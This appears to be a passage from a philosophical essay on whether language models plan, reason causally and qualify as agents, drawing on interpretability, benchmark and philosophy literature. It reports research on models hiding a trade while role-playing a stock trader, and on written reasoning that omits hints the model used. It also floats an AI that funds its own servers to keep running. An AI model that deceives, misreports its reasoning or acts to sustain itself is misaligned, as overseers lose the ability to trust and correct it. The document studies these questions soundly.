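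All three models can write rhyming couplets, so the finished poem doesn't show which of them relies on information at the line break. The result for Qwen and Llama doesn't rule out planning. They might form a plan at the last word of the first line, or look back at that word when they generate the rhyme.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to distinguish planning from improvising. An internal feature counts as a plan only if it represents a later word and if weakening it changes both the next word and at least one of the words leading up to the later one. A model that wrote the same line whatever the rhyme, and picked a rhyming word at the last moment, would be improvising. How often the rhyme changes doesn't distinguish the two, because the earlier words might stay the same.

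Planning may also depend on more general machinery. Lindsey and colleagues found a structure called J-space in a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a commentary on this work, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) compare J-space to the global workspace, which in their theory of the human brain makes information available to many specialised processes at once. Nobody designed or directly trained the model to have this structure, and Dehaene and Naccache think it emerged because it is useful for flexible planning. If so, disrupting it should harm planning more than it harms routine text continuation.

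Planning a rhyme is very easy for a language model because the model writes every word leading up to it. Considering "rabbit" and "habit" at the same time resembles the comparison of options in premise 2, but nothing unexpected can happen in the couplet to disrupt the plan. Planning in the world also requires knowing what actions cause.

### Causes in text

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* puts language models at the lowest of Pearl's three levels, association, because they learn correlations between prompts and responses. In 2023 Matej Zečević and colleagues called such models "causal parrots". In their view, a model can correctly say that aspirin relieves headaches because many people have written that it does, even if the model can't work out an effect that nobody has described.

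But text differs from the headache diary because much of it describes actions and their results. One example is the sentence "The pipes froze, so she turned up the heating, and by noon they had thawed." A network has to learn what people do about frozen pipes to predict the middle of this sentence, and what heating does to the pipes to predict the end. Zhu points out that next-token training can in this way teach both policies and the consequences of actions, although nobody designed it to.

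To find out whether a model can go beyond repeating such accounts, researchers have to ask about causes it can't have read about. In 2023 Zhijing Jin and colleagues wrote 10,000 yes-or-no questions that covered all of Pearl's levels, including some about invented things with nonsense names. GPT-4 got 62% right, and 70% when they told it to set out what causes what and then calculate, while guessing would get about 50%. GPT-4 is an old model, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

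Letting a model experiment is a better test. In 2025 Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a simulated version of a machine that psychologists use with children, which lights up when the right objects are put on it. The models usually discovered the rule when any one of the right objects was enough, but often failed when the machine needed two objects together, even when the evidence was just as good. Human adults have a similar bias, so the models may have learned it from human writing. The models could still learn a new causal rule by acting, which requires more than association.

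A network trained on text does learn one causal error, which is to treat its own output as evidence. Suppose 30% of patients have a bacterial infection, and doctors give antibiotics to exactly those patients, based on a laboratory result that the records omit. A network trained on the records will write "antibiotic" in 30% of new records, without any information about whether the patient is infected. It will then predict a bacterial infection with near certainty, because every patient in the records who received antibiotics had one. The patient's actual chance is still 30%. This error violates Ortega's rule, and Ortega and several colleagues described it in 2021. Further training on the results of the network's own actions can correct it, because those results show how often its guesses were wrong.

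### A Turing machine made of text

Bach said in *On Constructing Reality with Joscha Bach* that neural networks are already universal, since a large enough network can compute any computable function. This property is closer to universal approximation than to programmability. A language model also does a fixed amount of computation for each token because it has a fixed number of layers. It can do longer calculations only by writing down intermediate results and reading them back.

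Dale Schuurmans proved in 2023 that a language model can perform universal computation if it can read from and write to an external memory. He connected a model to the memory through a very simple program and showed that the combination could imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 internal states and two symbols. He used prompts to make the model follow the machine's rules, without retraining it.

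In 2024 Schuurmans, Hanjun Dai and Francesco Zanini removed the external memory and used the text itself as the tape. The model read symbols from the front and added new ones at the back, while the oldest dropped out of view. A list of 2,027 rules for reading and adding symbols this way can imitate the same universal machine. The researchers wrote a prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and checked that the model applied every rule correctly when the program always picked the top-scoring token. Because the list is finite, this check covers every step the machine could take.

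The proof assumes that the text can grow forever, and the method is absurdly slow. To change one symbol in the middle of the text, the model has to copy everything else from the front to the back. If the tape holds 1,000 symbols, each step of the imitated machine can take about 1,000 tokens, so 1,000 steps take about a million. In ordinary use, programs often pick tokens partly at random, and mistakes build up. With one wrong token in 100,000, the chance of getting through a million tokens without a mistake is

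(1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−10),

or about 1 in 22,000.

A system with a command line doesn't need any of this, because it can write a program and have an ordinary computer run it. If an agent has to predict how a queue of lorries will move through a new depot, it can write a simulation of the depot, try several timetables and act on the best one. This is the most literal case of premise 3, because the system builds new models and runs them on a universal computer. The loop is therefore programmable in a practical sense, but that isn't enough for agency, since an idle laptop is also programmable and isn't an agent.

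### From the model to the loop

A network outside any loop may not have made the choices described in its output. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Several questions later, the model gives 7 as the number it chose. If the program always picks the top-scoring token until the last answer and only then picks at random, repeated games will give different numbers, although the network was in exactly the same state in every game until it answered. The model therefore can't have already chosen 7 when it wrote "DONE".

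A loop can change this. If the system writes 7 in a private file and reads the file before answering, the number exists from the start and can guide everything the system does later. A system with a loop can also store two plans, with a forecast for each, and carry out the one with the better forecast. Many language models now write out this kind of reasoning before they act.

A model's written reasoning doesn't always determine its action. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into test questions and identified the cases where a model had used the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and in that of DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. A more direct test is to change a forecast in the written reasoning and see whether the action changes too. When Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered a model's reasoning in 2023, the effect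 on its answers was large for some tasks and almost zero for others. By this standard, a system may plan in some tasks and only appear to plan in others.

Systems that run in loops now complete programming tasks that take skilled people many hours. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, grades tasks by this human working time, which doesn't measure how far ahead a system looks. Suppose a task has 200 steps and the system gets each one right 90% of the time. With only one attempt at each step, its chance of finishing is 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion. If an error message follows every mistake and the system can try again, it will finish after about 222 attempts on average. It never has to think more than one step ahead, so a very capable Skinnerian creature could complete a task of this kind.

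Some long tasks include irreversible steps, such as deleting an old database after moving its contents, so the system has to work out beforehand what it will still need. Richens and colleagues' theorem suggests that a system which reliably achieved long, unfamiliar goals would have to encode how its world behaves, but it doesn't establish how long a task must be to rule out success through retrying. In the most informative test, researchers would change the rules of a familiar environment, tell the system about the change and allow it a single irreversible action.

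### What Bach made of language models

In his 2022 interview with Clearer Thinking, Bach called GPT-3 an autocomplete for language. He described its learning as purely statistical and said causal structure was much harder to discover this way. But he proposed a thought experiment that resembles today's loops. In it, one module turns a robot's sensor readings into a story about a robot, GPT-3 continues the story, and another module turns the continuation into movements. He asked in what way this system would not be intelligent. He noted that GPT-3 forgot everything after each request and would need a lasting memory to learn from what the robot did. He said he couldn't predict the limits of such models, and he disagreed with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thought the limits were obvious.

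Bach later credited the models with much more. He told Ashtari and McElhone that a language model can learn from text how far apart cities are and then draw a map, so it represents a world in space and not only words. He said it can also follow several possible continuations at once before dropping some. He added that people who say what language models will never do are often proved wrong by the next release.

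He hasn't weakened his criterion for agency to match. He says that a system that only watches videos or reads text doesn't learn that it is an agent, because it isn't one, though a prompt can get it to emulate one. In his conversation with Rutt, he kept the same definition of an agent and pointed out that a self-driving Waymo car learns from stored data and doesn't acquire new skills as it drives.

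By that criterion, a language model in a loop is an agent if its forecasts guide its actions towards a goal. It is less clear whether "emulating" an agent counts. A model can play a travel agent in a story without booking any flights, or play the same part in a loop and book a real one. Bach would find it hard to dismiss the second case as mere simulation, because he told Rutt that his own self is a simulation his brain runs of what it would be like if he existed.

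### Whether algorithms act

Jaeger denies that any of this amounts to agency. He accepts that software can have purposes, choose between tasks without human help and implement models of the physical world. But he holds that it always does so on behalf of a person or organisation and can't set goals of its own. He also says that an algorithm is a model of the world rather than something that has one, as the software of a self-driving car is a model of traffic.

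The second claim is hard to defend. Driving software can have one component that predicts where other cars will go and another that uses the prediction to choose a manoeuvre, so the system as a whole has a model and uses it. Jaeger also says that bacteria have predictive models, in a broad sense that doesn't require the models to represent anything. Software can easily have models in that sense.

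His claim about goals is more serious, and Barandiaran and Lola Almendros have made a related case by applying the organisational conditions to language models. They argue that a language model fails the individuality condition because its activity neither produces the model nor directly affects it. The network's internal settings are the same after a million conversations as before the first, unless its developers retrain it. They also argue that the model fails normativity because it generates no norms of its own, and partly fails interactional asymmetry because it isn't the lasting source of its interactions.

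Loops weaken some of these points. A system with a diary is affected by what it did yesterday, and a system that runs on a schedule doesn't wait for a user to speak. A harder case would be an AI system that had to earn the money for its own servers and stopped running if it couldn't. Its activity would help to keep it going, as a cell's does, although people would still make and repair the chips. Supporters of the organisational account who accept self-sustaining habits as agents would need a reason to reject such a system.

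Shkolnikov raises the problem of goals when discussing deception. A person who reads out a misleading script may deceive the listener, but the strategy came from whoever wrote the script. Similarly, a model that hides a trade while playing a stock trader may be following a role that the prompt or its training supplied. In experiments on two families of openly available models, he found that behaviour could look deceptive without the mechanism people suspected. He also found direct evidence that the recipient's knowledge could affect a model's preference for a misleading answer, but he holds that even this effect wouldn't make the model the agent of the deception.

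That is a reasonable view about who came up with the deception, but it doesn't settle whether the model acts. A sheepdog herds because breeders selected its ancestors for herding and a shepherd trained it and signaled it to start, but the dog still cuts off the straying sheep itself. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* separates autonomy over means from autonomy over ends, and includes only autonomy over means in functional agency. An AI system can clearly have a good deal of autonomy over means without autonomy over ends. Jaeger could reply that the sheepdog, unlike the software, also has a goal nobody gave it, which is to stay alive, but his case would then depend on self-production again.

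Patrick Butlin, a philosopher, argues in *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency* (2024) that learning can make a system an agent, as Jaeger thinks being alive does. In supervised training, a system is given the correct output for each input, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from the results of what it tries. Butlin holds that a system trained by reinforcement can meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, because it comes to produce outputs for the sake of their results. If it also uses a model of its environment to search through future courses of action, he thinks it is reasonable to say that it acts for reasons.

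On this view, Q-learning is enough for minimal agency, so premise 2 is false of agency in general but roughly true of acting for reasons. Language models that only predict text don't meet Butlin's condition in the same way, but developers now use reinforcement learning to train many language models on long tasks with tools. A critic can object that the learning usually stops before anyone uses the system, so what remains may be like the habit of Adams's rats, which kept pressing the lever after its reward had lost its value. Whether this objection succeeds depends on the system, because one that changes course when told its goal has lost its value is not acting from habit alone.

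Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2024) describes a system's agency on five dimensions instead of setting a single threshold: how far it pursues goals, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how far ahead it plans, and whether it acts for reasons. Adding tools to a language model greatly increases its effect on the world but may leave its planning unchanged. A chess program plans well within its game but can affect almost nothing outside it. With such profiles, people can describe how two systems differ without agreeing on what "agent" means, but they still have to decide how much each dimension counts before they can classify a system as an agent or not.

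### Agency and moral consideration

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues need something close to a yes or no on whether an AI system is an agent, because they argue in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that agency might give it interests that people ought to consider. Most arguments about the moral standing of machines depend on whether they are conscious, which nobody knows how to settle. The paper proposes another basis for moral standing, which it calls robust agency. This requires more than pursuing a goal and might include having states like beliefs and desires, planning with them and reflecting on them. The paper argues that there is a realistic chance that some AI systems will have robust agency before long, though it doesn't claim that current ones do, and that AI companies should therefore start assessing their systems for it. The main objection is that nothing can go well or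 badly for a being that feels nothing, however cleverly it pursues its aims. A firm can compare plans, revise its goals and give reasons for what it does, yet few people think that closing it wrongs the firm itself, as opposed to its workers and owners. Defenders can answer that some theories of welfare count the frustration of a desire as bad even if nobody feels it, and that they need only a reasonable chance that such a theory is right.
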